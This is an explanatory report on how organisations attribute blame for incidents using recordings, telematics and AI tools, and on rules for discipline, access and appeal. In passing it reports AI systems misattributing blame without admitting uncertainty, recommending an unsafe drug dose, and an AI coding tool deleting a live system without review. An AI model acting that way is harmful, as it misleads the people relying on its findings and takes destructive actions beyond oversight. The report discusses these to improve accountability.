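The 98 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from 151 questionnaires that 81 people filled in, some of them several times. Only about four of the seven or eight team members attended each debriefing, and those who stayed away gave no opinion. Primary surgeons were the most satisfied. The study didn't count incident reports before or after. Grantcharov co-wrote it but took no part in designing it or analysing its results. The study shows that volunteers can find a recording useful when a trusted outsider leads the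 discussion.

At another hospital, staff turned the cameras round or unplugged them, and some surgeons and other staff refused to work in the rooms that had them, MIT Technology Review reports. Surgeons there took up to six months to get used to the cameras. Trust grew after managers explained to staff individually how the system hid identities and deleted recordings. At the first American installation, in New York, staff stopped talking during operations because they feared the recording, according to a trade blog, Apex Anesthesia's *The OR Black Box®*. If that is accurate, the recorder suppressed conversations in which a nurse might have warned a surgeon.

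Recordings that hospitals promise are anonymous can still reveal who was in the room. Campbell, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *Interprofessional staff perspectives on the adoption of OR black box technology*, found that staff at a Texas hospital linked successful adoption to trust and a constructive culture, and anonymity is one thing hospitals offer to earn that trust. Stanford Medicine (2022) says it blurs faces, distorts voices, deletes recordings after 30 days and gives feedback about the system, not the individual. Until deletion, however, administrators can see the room number, the time and the patient's record number, according to MIT Technology Review. Anyone who can also see the roster could work out who was there.

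The Ottawa Hospital instead let staff and patients opt out of a recording up to 48 hours after the operation. Boet, Etherington and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*, describe this policy and a year of preparation with 23 meetings and other activities, more than 200 participants and ten staff "champions" who answered colleagues' questions. The opt-out must have made the recorder easier to accept, but it also made the record partly voluntary. A surgeon who had made a serious mistake could withdraw the recording that showed it, so the hospital would still depend on her willingness to disclose it.

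### What surgical staff expect

The largest survey of staff suggests that many see the benefits of recording but don't trust it. Slosse, Allemang--Trivalle and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, surveyed 699 French surgeons, anaesthetists and specialist nurses in 2023 and 2024.

| Share of French staff who expected or felt this | Surgical staff | Anaesthesia staff |
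|---|---|---|
| Better professional practice and quality of care | 83% | 70% |
| More stress for staff and patients | 79% | 81% |
| Use for surveillance and control by superiors | 81% | 83% |
| Use of the data against staff | 78% | 76% |
| Harm to relations between colleagues | 70% | 68% |
| Risks avoidable through measures taken beforehand | 53% | 38% |
| Mistrust about working in a room with a recorder | 54% | 63% |

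Nearly all respondents wanted clear rules on who owns the data and how it may be used. But only about half of the surgical staff, and fewer of the anaesthesia staff, thought that precautions could remove the risks, so a good policy might not reassure the rest. Few respondents had worked with a recorder, so their answers mostly reflect what they imagine it would be like. Only 22 to 36 per cent of those who opened the questionnaire completed it, and the most worried may be overrepresented.

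Attitudes to recording vary by country. Strandbygaard, Dose and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare professionals’ perception of safety culture and the Operating Room*, surveyed 100 staff in Copenhagen before their hospital installed a recorder and compared them with 43 in Toronto. Among the Danes, 18 per cent were concerned about sharing digital information (13 per cent concerned and 5 per cent extremely concerned), against 45 per cent of the Canadians, though the questions covered digital privacy in general. Half of the Canadians expected more lawsuits because of the recorder, while the Danes were mostly unworried. Strandbygaard and colleagues note that patients rarely sue in Scandinavia and that social trust there is high, which suggests that some of the fear is of courts more than managers.

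Nippak, Ross and colleagues (2025) surveyed all 50 nurses on one Ontario unit for *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)*. They found that 58 per cent expected a recorder to improve safety culture and 28 per cent did not. Nurses split almost evenly on whether it would improve communication, and 88 per cent had never worked with one. Only nine added comments. One thought staff might see the recorder as "a way to punish team members", and another predicted that nurses would be anxious and distracted and give worse care. None of these surveys measured psychological safety before and after a recorder was introduced, or counted reports.

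Many patients want recordings to be available as legal evidence, which staff fear. In the French survey, 85 per cent of 132 patients supported recording, and 70 per cent of those who had suffered complications wanted recordings available as legal evidence, compared with 47 per cent of the others. *The OR black box in urology* (Risch, Hügelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96 per cent of 316 German urology patients agreed to have their operations recorded. Deleting recordings after 30 days makes it safer for staff to be open, but an injured patient who learns of the mistake after that will find no video.

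### From pilots to delivery drivers

When recording and reporting have worked side by side, people who could punish staff could not easily find out who was on the recording, and someone the staff trusted asked them for the reasons behind what was recorded. The organisation also kept a separate channel for events the recorder could not detect. Airlines also promise that pilots will not be worse off for explaining an event. Where staff doubted any of this, some hid from the recorder or stopped cooperating.

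These conditions depend partly on bargaining power. An airline cannot quickly replace its pilots, and their union can end the agreement if the airline misuses the data. In Amsterdam the works council had to approve the recorder. A driver for one of Amazon's contractors usually has no union to negotiate for her. Her camera events already count in her rating, whereas the pilots' template keeps such records out of personal files. A gatekeeper whom the company could appoint and dismiss would offer her little protection.

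Managers also decide whom to ask partly by whether they see the job as skilled. Airlines assume that a captain may know something that isn't in the data. Derek knew why the gap in front of his van kept closing, but the scoring formula couldn't take his explanation into account. In a warehouse, the person who keeps dropping boxes may be the only one who knows that the new tape fails in the cold.

In surgery, French nurses were more positive about the benefits of recording than the doctors they worked with, perhaps because a recording could support their account against a surgeon's. So less powerful staff may not always fear recording more. But these nurses are licensed professionals in hospitals that need them, so their answers are weak evidence of how warehouse workers on temporary contracts would feel.

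Pattern analysis should transfer more easily, since it requires neither names nor a strong union. Suppose a delivery company's cameras flag 50 cases of following too closely in a month, and 30 of them, involving 12 drivers, happen on the same slip road. The company could change the route without looking at any driver's score. It would still need the drivers to explain that the trouble starts at four o'clock, when the factory beside the road changes shifts.

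## Should the finding name a person, a team or neither?

The delivery company can change the slip-road route without naming a driver, because 30 flags in one place suggest that the road is the problem. The retailer has no such pattern, only one outage, one change and one author. It must decide whether its finding should name Hanna, name her team, or describe the conditions that let the mistake through. No study appears to have compared these options by counting the reports that staff filed afterwards. The evidence comes instead from injury bonuses in factories and on building sites, from hospital reviews and from tests of software.

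### Reasons to name the person

A patient who received the wrong drug may reasonably want to know who gave it, why, and what that person will do differently. "The process failed" can sound like a refusal to answer. Dekker's restorative approach also needs particular people, because someone has to explain what happened and listen to the person who was harmed. But the patient can have that conversation without the hospital publishing the nurse's name to all its staff. Customers affected by the payment outage have a weaker claim to a name, because they want their money and an explanation, and the retailer owes them both.

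Another reason is deterrence. The threat of punishment can influence a choice, such as releasing a change that one suspects is wrong, but not a slip. An organisation that never records names might also overlook an employee whose recklessness contributes to repeated incidents. For *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, Challinor, Berzins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 professionals at two English mental health trusts that had replaced root cause analysis with investigations of the wider system. All 19 thought the new investigations more robust, and interviewees expected blame to ease over time. Some still feared "missing the bad apple", and one said that people sometimes really had done wrong.

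Naming everybody is a poor answer to that worry. If the retailer's tool names the author of any change that comes just before a failure, a careful engineer and a reckless one get the same public message. The threat deters recklessness only if the organisation first finds out whether the engineer was careful or reckless.

Names can also make a review more precise. The incident-management software company incident.io argues in *Whose fault was it anyway?* that reviews without names become vague and meandering. Its example is an engineer who presses a button and triggers an incident. A review that never identifies the engineer may lead to a better button, but reviewers can't ask whether someone with that experience should have had access to it, or whether the training was good enough. This is a sound reason for reviewers to know who pressed the button, but a weaker reason to tell everyone else,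 since a description such as "an engineer in her first month" gives readers what they need to judge the training.

### Does leaving out the name imply guilt?

Lorin Hochstein, the engineer who worries about AI agents making complex failures worse, names everyone involved when he writes incident reports. In *Naming names in incident writeups*, a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, he argues that anonymity signals that "the names are omitted to protect the guilty". He wants colleagues to see incidents as a normal product of the system and to think that the same thing could have happened to them. So he tells the story from the point of view of the people in it and tries to show that each action was reasonable at the time. Readers who see that a colleague they respect made a mistake, and why, have less reason to treat mistakes as shameful.

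A reader replied that most people expect a name beside a bad action to mean something other than what Hochstein intends. The reader thought Hochstein would have to explain his convention to every new employee, and that some would still look at the name and conclude that "it's ALWAYS them".

The argument depends on an investigation that the retailer's tool doesn't do. Hochstein's version of the payment outage would name Hanna, the reviewer who made the same assumption, and probably whoever decided that changes should go to every server at once. It would explain what each of them had been thinking, and its main subject would be the missing unit. The tool published only Hanna's name, six minutes into the outage, before anyone had asked her anything.

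A language model could produce something that looks more like Hochstein's reports, but he doubts it would be worth much. In Surfing Complexity's *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), he welcomes software that gathers the material but objects to software that writes the report, because putting an explanation into words shows an author whether it fits the evidence. A model may invent connections between systems, and it won't talk to the people involved. Bad code tends to fail a test and a bad diagnosis leaves the service down, but a wrong report can sit unnoticed in an archive for years.

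Suppose the retailer told a model to presume good faith. The model might write that Hanna "reasonably took the value to be in seconds", which would be kind and true. But it might write much the same about an engineer who had known the value was wrong, so the sentence would give Hanna's colleagues no reason to believe it.

Hochstein's case for naming therefore holds when a person has interviewed those involved, names all of them, and works somewhere used to the practice. It would also be wise to ask for their consent, because they are the ones harmed if readers miss the point. The case doesn't hold for an automatic message with one name in it. His warning about anonymity still matters when designing such a message. If the retailer's tool normally displayed an author but wrote "name withheld" after serious outages, the omission would look like an accusation, and any engineer could find the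 name in the change log. A message format with no author field avoids that hint, although people could still look up the name.

### Listing contributing factors

One detailed proposal for findings without a culprit comes from medicine. Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct cases that went badly and look for lessons. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig et al., 2026) proposes the same for errors and near misses that involve clinical AI, in a process that is "blame-free but not accountability-free". Reviewers would follow the case from the patient's details through the AI's output to what the clinician understood and did, and look for the points where risk entered or spread.

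One of their illustrative cases is a close cousin of Hanna's. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis, new to a clinic, asks for more methotrexate. Her old records give a dose of 10 milligrams but don't say how often, and her pill bottle says daily. Patients normally take this drug weekly for arthritis, and taking it every day can kill them. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as an assistant to the doctor, recommended refilling the daily dose. The review records four things:

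- Trigger: the old records were incomplete and the bottle carried a dangerous instruction.
- Mechanism: the AI deferred to the bottle and missed a well-known hazard.
- Effect on care: a clinician could have followed an unsafe recommendation.
- Corrective action: the clinic adds an automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate, a warning when outside records are incomplete, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

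The last item provides accountability, since every review must end with a corrective action, an owner, a timetable and a plan for follow-up. The owner is named as responsible for the repair, not for the mistake. For the payment outage, the owner might be the head of the team that runs the settings page, who took no part in that day's events but can add the unit.

There is little evidence for the method so far. Two reviewers classified five cases in the four ways and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both are among the framework's four authors, and Mui and colleagues say that it still needs testing in real hospitals. They designed it for mistakes by a clinical AI, so using it when an AI investigates an employee's mistake would extend it beyond that purpose. Even for its intended use, they would leave the final classification to a panel of people.

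Aviation has a classification that would also keep a tool from stopping at the last person to act. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the scheme, known as HFACS, which sorts causes into four levels. Applied to the outage, they might look like this:

| Level | In the payment outage | Could the tool find it in the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | Hanna typed 30, meaning seconds | The number, but not the meaning |
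| Precondition | The settings page shows no unit | No |
| Supervision | One reviewer, with the same habits, could approve the change | Only that someone approved it |
| Organisation | A manager decided that changes should go everywhere at once | Only that this change did |

If the tool had to fill in every row or write "unknown", it couldn't issue a finding that listed only Hanna's change, and readers could see from the unknowns how little information it had.

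Models rarely write "unknown", however. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) studied chains of AI agents that handled documents such as inspection records and certificates, with an omission introduced at varying points in the chain. GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first link in 95 per cent of cases, almost regardless of where the omission had occurred or which document was missing. Its answers contained about 2 per cent of the information needed to locate the true source, against about 31 per cent for a Claude model. The agents could leave the source blank, but did so in no more than 0.3 per cent of the cases they escalated. Since permission to say "unknown" is not enough, it would be safer to leave the line empty by default and let the tool fill it only when it can cite the record behind the claim.

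A list of factors can be so long, and so unclear about who should address them, that nobody acts on it. It can also shift blame to someone else. Several interviewees in the English trusts thought the new investigations had moved accountability from frontline staff to middle managers. In the retailer's case, "the page showed no unit" could become a charge against whoever designed the page. The designer should be asked the same questions as Hanna about what they knew and how much time they had.

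Software may also leave things out. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* describes a study in which 18 Google security analysts compared summaries of 50 real incidents. They preferred the human summary in 128 comparisons and the model's in 83. The model working alone had omitted important details in 35 per cent of the comparisons and introduced factual errors in 42 per cent. Summaries that a person and a model wrote together did better. Models also have more information when people have already described the incident. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) gave four models 19 written accounts of radiotherapy incidents and asked for root causes, lessons and suggested actions, whereas the retailer's tool had only a log.

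### Naming the team

Naming the team takes the pressure off a single person and often describes the work better. "The payments team released a wrong time limit" covers both Hanna and the colleague who approved her change. The team can also fix problems that neither could fix alone, such as its habit of having only one person check small changes.

But the tool would choose a team the same way it chose Hanna, by looking up whose change came last. A different team owns the page, and a manager outside both teams may be responsible for the decision to release everywhere at once. If the company then counted outages by team, the payments team would look bad partly because it makes many changes.

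Naming a team may also fail to keep individuals anonymous. If one of a hospital pharmacy's 14 staff covers each night and software attributes a 02:00 dosing error to "the night team", anyone who can see the rota can identify the person. Anonymity depends on how many people could have made the error, given what the reader already knows. Team size is a poor guide to that number. A payments team may have ten engineers, but if only two can change time limits and one was on holiday, the finding identifies the other.

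Naming only "the payments team" might hide Hanna's identity from the marketing department, where nobody would look her up, but the nine people she works with will still know who is meant. Whether she admits her next mistake depends largely on them, because psychological safety is a property of the team.

If a team finding carries a penalty or a lost bonus, it changes the colleagues' interests too. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes a similar arrangement, bonuses for low injury rates. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found workers afraid of reprisals for reporting risky conditions. These findings don't prove that the bonuses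 caused the silence, but they made people suspicious of such schemes.

Suppose each of ten workers gets $100 if nobody reports an injury all year. A worker who reports one loses $100, and the other nine lose $900 between them. With individual bonuses, the other nine would lose nothing and would have no reason to talk her out of reporting. Experts told GAO that this kind of pressure was a particular danger when a whole team's reward depended on nobody being injured. In the economists' experiments on free-riding, a silent worker gained when a teammate owned up, whereas here he loses money.

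The mechanism is clearer than the measured effect. GAO found only two studies that tested whether safety incentives affect injury reporting. Neither found an effect, but both relied on workers' perceptions rather than counts of reports.

A later survey points, if anything, the other way. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices around St Louis and Chicago. Where crews could earn rewards for low injury reporting, 57 per cent said workers on their site reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with about 46 per cent elsewhere. Where workers faced discipline for being injured, the figure was 24 per cent, against 48 per cent elsewhere.

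The carpenters' own comments conflict. One thought prizes were the only thing that worked. Another described the rule on some crews as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." The statistics are inconclusive because employers that offer prizes may also run better sites, and apprentices were estimating what their colleagues did. Only 84 respondents worked under group rewards. Still, the survey supports the concern about individual discipline more than the concern about group bonuses. An organisation that replaced a reprimand for Hanna with a lost bonus for her team might be choosing the lesser harm, but it need not do either.

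Pressure on a team can also come from outside the organisation. GAO estimated that 38 per cent of contract manufacturers whose prospective customers had asked about injury rates offered bonuses for low rates, compared with 13 per cent of those whose customers had not asked. Amazon's delivery contractors similarly passed the pressure of their own scorecards on to drivers. A finding that names only a company or a team can therefore still lead to a search for an individual to blame within it.

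American regulators have relaxed their position on such bonuses. In 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) treated them as generally suspect because they could lead workers to keep quiet or press others to do so, according to *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (2018), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Two years later OSHA accepted them on conditions. Stille (2018), in *Clarification of OSHA's Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs*, told inspectors that an employer could withhold a prize after a reported injury if it had taken adequate steps to ensure that employees felt free to report. A promise of no retaliation might not be enough when a report meant that people lost a substantial reward. Stille suggested that employers offset this effect by also rewarding people who point out unsafe conditions. By the same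 logic, a retailer could credit the payments team for revealing a near miss, which would give Hanna's colleagues a reason to encourage reporting.

### What the tool would write

Here is how the retailer's message might read under each option, using only what the tool could know six minutes into the outage.

| Finding | Message |
|---|---|
| Person | Probable cause: configuration change by Hanna. |
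| Team | Probable cause: configuration change by the payments team. |
| Neither | Payments began to fail within a minute of a change that set the bank time limit to 30 milliseconds. The change went to every server at once. Suggested step: restore the previous limit. Not known: whether 30 milliseconds was intended, how the settings page displays the value, whether this has nearly happened before. |

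The last message is the most useful to the people trying to restore payments because it identifies the setting and how to undo the change. It also does less damage if the tool is wrong. If a failing disk had caused the outage, the first message would have accused an innocent person in front of the company, while the last would have wasted a few minutes of someone's time.

The engineers may still need Hanna quickly. The tool can send her a private question, such as "The bank time limit is now 30 milliseconds. Is that what you meant?", and tell the person in charge of the response how to reach her. Her answer, that she meant seconds, would reveal the missing unit during the outage. After the repair, a person would interview her, the reviewer and the owners of the page, and replace the unknowns with what they said.

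The final unknown is an open question about near misses, meant to encourage the engineer who typed the same number three weeks earlier to come forward. Nobody has tested whether people respond to such a question.

### When a named finding is warranted

It is justified to name a person as at fault when evidence beyond the tool's own record indicates that they intended harm or knowingly disregarded a serious risk, and the people making the finding have heard their explanation. If Tomas had been stealing morphine, the hospital would have to name him to the licensing board, because patients elsewhere could be in danger. While the hospital is still unsure, it can protect patients by suspending his access to the drug cabinet, which requires suspicion but not a finding.

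Sometimes a finding should name a person out of fairness to them. Everyone at the retailer has already read that Hanna's change caused the outage. If the review finds that the page misled both her and her reviewer, a correction that mentions "an engineer" won't clear her, so she should be able to ask for one that uses her name.

A tool can help decide which cases deserve a closer look, but people should make the finding. For failures of AI agents, Jarmak separates triage, which ranks cases for investigation, from a verdict, which needs enough evidence for another reviewer to challenge it. Jarmak also warns against inferring obligations from hindsight. In Hanna's case, this means asking what the retailer required of engineers on the day of the change and ignoring any rule about units it wrote the week after.

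One manager is probably not enough to classify an unsafe act reliably. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed short animated films of unsafe acts to 449 health workers, managers and members of the public in Spain. Each person sorted the acts into honest error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, the categories Marx popularised. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing, and they did best on reckless behaviour, at 67.4 per cent. The researchers' classification may also be wrong, since they settled it by consensus after a pilot with 60 professionals. They left out fatal cases so that the outcome would influence people's judgement less. Real managers, who know how much damage was done, may do worse.

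A panel helps where individuals mostly agree with the reference. If three people judged a reckless act independently and each had a 67.4 per cent chance of matching the reference, at least two of them would match it about 75 per cent of the time. At 48.4 per cent each, a majority would match it slightly less often than one person would. Panel members who talk first, or who have all read the tool's verdict, aren't independent, so they should write down their judgements before they discuss the case. The figures support naming people for recklessness, but give little support for naming them for at-risk behaviour, where the proper response is coaching and the boundary is in dispute.

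### When the employee says the AI did it

Suppose again that a coding assistant proposed the value 30 and Hanna accepted it. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the 8,800 employees in an IBM survey said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. IBM also surveyed 1,500 heads of human resources, and 41 per cent of them believed that many employees might not feel safe challenging an AI's output.

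Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer interviewed for the article, thinks employers should treat AI as an ordinary work tool. She would ask whether the employee had training, knew and followed the policy, used judgement and checked the output. Someone who did all that and still made a mistake is in a different position from someone who pasted an unread answer into a message to a client. She advises against fixed penalties for particular mistakes, and wants employers to investigate and hear the employee first.

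This test works only if checking was realistic. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, a chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not have. The nurse, whose job is now to catch such errors, misses it and takes the blame. They borrow Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs responsibility for the failure of a larger system. Elish illustrated it with an aircraft accident. Certification covered the autopilot but not the way pilots and autopilot worked together, so if the autopilot did what its certificate required, only the pilot could be found to have failed. The retailer would be reasoning the same way if it counted the assistant as working whenever it returned a valid number.

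Accounts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud division differ on how far an AI tool was to blame. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes without oversight, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate" a system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* describes the underlying question as who, or what, is responsible when such a tool goes wrong.

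The two accounts are compatible on the main points. The tool reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve what it did. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems, a sensible fix that has little to do with whether the user or the AI was at fault. A finding of either "user error" or "AI error" would have left out the lack of review.

Hanna's employer can examine the assistant's role only if it has kept the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and companies using agents keep the information investigators need to test each possible cause. Mui and colleagues would collect the prompt, the output, the model version, and what a safe output would have looked like. They treat missing records as a weakness in the institution's own controls. That is fairer than treating Hanna's account as an excuse she has failed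 to prove, which is roughly what happened to the sub-postmasters.

How an organisation treats "the AI did it" will also affect what people report. If blaming the AI always excused them, they would have less reason to check its output. They would leave the assistant out of their reports if admitting its use always counted against them, and the organisation would hear less about the assistant's mistakes. Mui and colleagues expect reviewers to see mostly cases in which clinicians noticed the AI's part and said so. The finding can record plainly that the assistant proposed 30, Hanna accepted it, her reviewer approved it, and none of them had a unit to check it against.

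Her own conduct is a separate matter. If the assistant had also warned her that 30 milliseconds would stop payments and she had released the change anyway, its suggestion would not excuse her.

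## Which rules on access, discipline and appeal protect reporting?

Even if the retailer takes Hanna's name out of its outage message, it could still search the change log for her name when it decides on her bonus. How openly she speaks after the next outage will depend partly on who may use such records, for what purpose, and whether she can respond to them. Unions, regulators and legislators have written many rules about this. Apart from the counts of aviation reports before and after changes in the law, nobody appears to have measured how any of these rules affects reporting, so the case for most of them rests on how they change the risk of speaking up.

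### Keeping reports away from discipline

European aviation law has the most detailed version of this rule. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, requires airlines, airports, maintenance firms and air traffic services to collect reports of dangerous events from their staff. Each must appoint at least one person to handle the reports independently. Other staff may see the names in a report only when absolutely necessary to investigate for safety purposes, and nobody may use the information to attribute blame or liability.

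Limiting access matters as much as limiting use. If Hanna's manager reads that she didn't check the unit, a rule against quoting this in a reprimand can't stop him from remembering it when he chooses whom to promote.

If independent handlers keep names from managers, a manager may not learn that one employee keeps making the same error. Denmark's law for air traffic controllers therefore lets the employer retrain a controller, but never as a penalty. Independent handlers also cost money, so the EU regulation lets small organisations share them.

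These barriers protect the report, but an attribution tool creates a second record that they don't cover. The retailer can't restrict engineers' access to its change log, because they need it for their work. It could send the tool's messages only to the people restoring the service, forbid managers to use the log in appraisals, and record every search for a person's name. If a manager looked up Hanna's changes the week before her appraisal, the search would then be on record.

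### How long records last

Deleting records early prevents a manager who wants to get rid of someone from searching years of data for a pretext. Employees who admit a mistake also needn't worry that the company will add it to a long list of earlier ones. Some hospitals delete operating-theatre recordings after 30 days for this reason.

The main drawback of deleting recordings is that it also destroys evidence that could help the employee. Suppose a delivery company deletes video after 30 days, and a driver learns on day 40 that she lost a quarterly bonus because of a clip from day 3. She can no longer show that another car cut in front of her. Employees need to hear about an alert well before the company deletes the recording, and an appeal should suspend the deletion. A company can also delete names and video early but keep counts of alerts by place and time, which is enough to find a dangerous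 slip road.

The EU's AI Act will soon require employers that use high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A log entry can be much less revealing than a video, so a company could still delete the video sooner.

### When software supplies the only evidence

The 2023 agreement between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union has one of the best-known American clauses on automated evidence. It runs until July 2028. In the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023), the section on technology and discipline contains these rules:

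- UPS may not discipline an employee solely on information from GPS, telematics (data that a vehicle transmits about its location and use) or a similar successor system, unless the employee intended to defraud the company.
- UPS must confirm any other violation that warrants dismissal by direct observation or other corroborating evidence.
- Before a warning notice based solely on these systems, UPS must hold a counselling session about an identical infraction.
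- Vehicles may not have inward-facing cameras, and UPS must disable any driver-facing functions built into other devices. It may not use forward-facing cameras for discipline.
- Sensors that face the driver may trigger a sound in the cab when the driver is distracted. During training and the 30-day probationary period, they may also identify occasions for coaching.

The first and third rules are hard to reconcile. The Teamsters (2023) told members that the new language prevents any discipline based solely on technology, but the third rule seems to allow a warning notice on automated evidence alone after one counselling session. A driver whose seat-belt sensor records two violations might have to ask a grievance panel which rule prevails.

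The fraud exception could discourage drivers from explaining themselves. It makes dishonesty the only charge that UPS can prove with technology alone, and a driver who describes her day risks contradicting the GPS. In *Technology Harassment and “Dishonesty”*, TDU, a reform group within the union, complained that UPS had used this exception under an earlier contract to dismiss drivers for falsifying records. The 2023 contract offers some protection, because a driver's "failure to accurately recall what is reflected by the technology" is not dishonesty by itself.

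Enforcing the camera rule depends on checking what the devices do, because the contract allows them if their driver-facing functions don't work, and lets the union demand evidence that UPS has disabled those functions. WSWS's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers* (2025), from a socialist site hostile to the union's leaders, reported that since 2020 UPS had been installing devices that use AI to analyse driving, and treated this as proof that the rule had failed. The installations alone don't settle whether UPS has broken the rule.

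Other haulage agreements set different limits. TDU reported that the union's 2022–2026 agreement with DHL allowed outward-facing cameras but required the company to disable audio and driver-facing recording. TDU's *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras* describes a ban at TForce Freight, formerly UPS Freight, on inward-facing cameras and on discipline based on outward-facing ones. Law Insider's *Computer Tracking Devices* reproduces a clause from the TForce agreement that bars discipline based solely on GPS or other devices, except for conduct that creates imminent danger or for conduct "such as dishonesty or recklessness resulting in a serious accident". The recklessness exception makes a driver's protection depend on the outcome, which David Marx warned against. Two drivers could take the same reckless risk, and that exception would apply only to the one who had a serious accident.

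Rules that require a second piece of evidence make an employer look beyond the tool's record. They don't work if the employer counts a manager's agreement as that evidence, because reviewers often accept a harsh judgement from an AI. The change log can't corroborate the message about Hanna either, because the message was based on it. The second piece of evidence has to come from an independent source, such as a witness, a separate instrument or an inspection of the settings page.

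Corroboration can also come from the employee. If a company needs a second piece of evidence before it can punish a driver, the driver's own account is the most convenient source. Suppose a UPS vehicle's telematics record a sudden swerve that nobody saw. UPS cannot dismiss the driver if she says nothing, but if she reports that she swerved because she was reading a text message, it has its corroboration. The section contains no rule against using her report this way. A ban on discipline from automated evidence alone can therefore give employees a reason not to report, unless the organisation also refuses to count voluntary reports as corroboration.

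### Discipline by published thresholds

New York City lets its agencies discipline drivers of city vehicles on a telematics alert alone, but limits which alerts count. The city's *Telematics Alert and Disciplinary Matrix* (25 March 2026) sets out limits that the parties agreed on, some as a pilot programme.

| Alert | What the driver may face |
|---|---|
| 20 mph or more over the speed limit, for any length of time | Counselling memo, reprimand or further discipline |
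| Unauthorised use of the vehicle, or tampering with the device | The same |
| 11 to 19 mph over the limit | A warning, and discipline only after 50 or more violations a week in at least four weeks |
| Illegal idling | A warning, and discipline only after more than an hour a week in at least four weeks, without an operational reason |
| No seat belt | A warning, and discipline only after alerts on three or more days in a week |
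| Up to 10 mph over the limit | A notification only |
| Harsh braking, acceleration or cornering | A notification only |

Drivers can see in advance what will count against them. Few of Amazon's contract drivers could do this with their weekly ratings. The last row also matters for safety because harsh braking is often a sign of a near miss, such as a child running into the road, and a driver who expects a penalty for braking may brake later.

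Under these limits, someone who drove 15 mph too fast 49 times every week would receive only warnings. But a single reading of 20 mph over the speed limit counts, while lesser speeding must last ten seconds. A brief GPS error or an outdated speed limit on the map could therefore put a careful driver in the top row.

The matrix also leaves a gap for people who report, because it applies only to discipline "triggered solely by a telematics alert". An agency may still investigate an infraction that it learns of independently, use telematics to verify it, and impose discipline outside the matrix. If a driver brakes hard because he was looking at his phone and says nothing, the braking alert can lead only to a notification. If he reports the near miss and the reason, his report could give the agency an independent basis for discipline. The matrix makes no exception for voluntary reports. It is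 unclear whether any agency has used one this way, but the possibility might deter a cautious driver from reporting.

### Seeing the record and answering it

An employee can correct a record only if she knows it exists. The UPS agreement gives employees rights mainly over records of working time. An employee or the union can inspect the hours recorded on her handheld device, and UPS had to provide a payroll system by January 2026 that shows when a manager altered a record and the type of change. The agreement also provides that employees are not responsible for work that someone else does on an electronic device under their name. A hospital could adopt the same rule for the nurse whose colleague used her login at the drug cabinet.

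The New York drivers can answer a written counselling memo within ten days. The answer goes into the personnel file with the memo, but the driver can't challenge the memo, because the parties agreed that it doesn't count as discipline. Even if the driver proves that the speed limit on the map was wrong, the memo would stay on file. For discipline beyond a memo or written warning, the usual contractual and statutory procedures apply.

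Adding context matters because the record often shows what someone did but not why. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) recounts a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that the delivery platform Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised couriers for missing work, even when they were sick or on strike. It also describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey doesn't show how many of the others were at fault, since some may not have appealed.

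Appeals take staff time to review. If 1,000 drivers each contest two alerts a year and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 1,000 hours, a little more than half of one full-time job. An organisation that can't spare that time could reduce the number of alerts that count against people, as New York did with harsh braking. It could also treat appeals as reports. A driver who contests an alert by explaining that a sign is hidden behind a tree has told the company about a hazard, and the company loses that information if the reviewer only accepts or rejects the appeal.

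### Credit for coming forward

Barring managers from using a report doesn't give anyone a reason to write one. When software has already linked an incident to a person, she will face the consequences whether or not she explains what happened. Suppose Hanna would lose 6 from these consequences, on the invented scale used for the reporting decision. If she explains, she loses another 1 in time and embarrassment, and an expected 1 because a manager might use her words against her. Her total loss is then 8, compared with 6 if she stays silent. A rule that managers can't use her words reduces the loss from explaining to 7, which is still more than 6. Even with the rule, she gains by explaining only if the explanation reduces her punishment by more than 1.

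Organisations can give that reduction as credit for reporting, as the American aviation regulator does with its ten-day waiver, even if somebody else noticed the violation first. Neither the UPS section on technology and discipline nor the New York matrix gives such credit.

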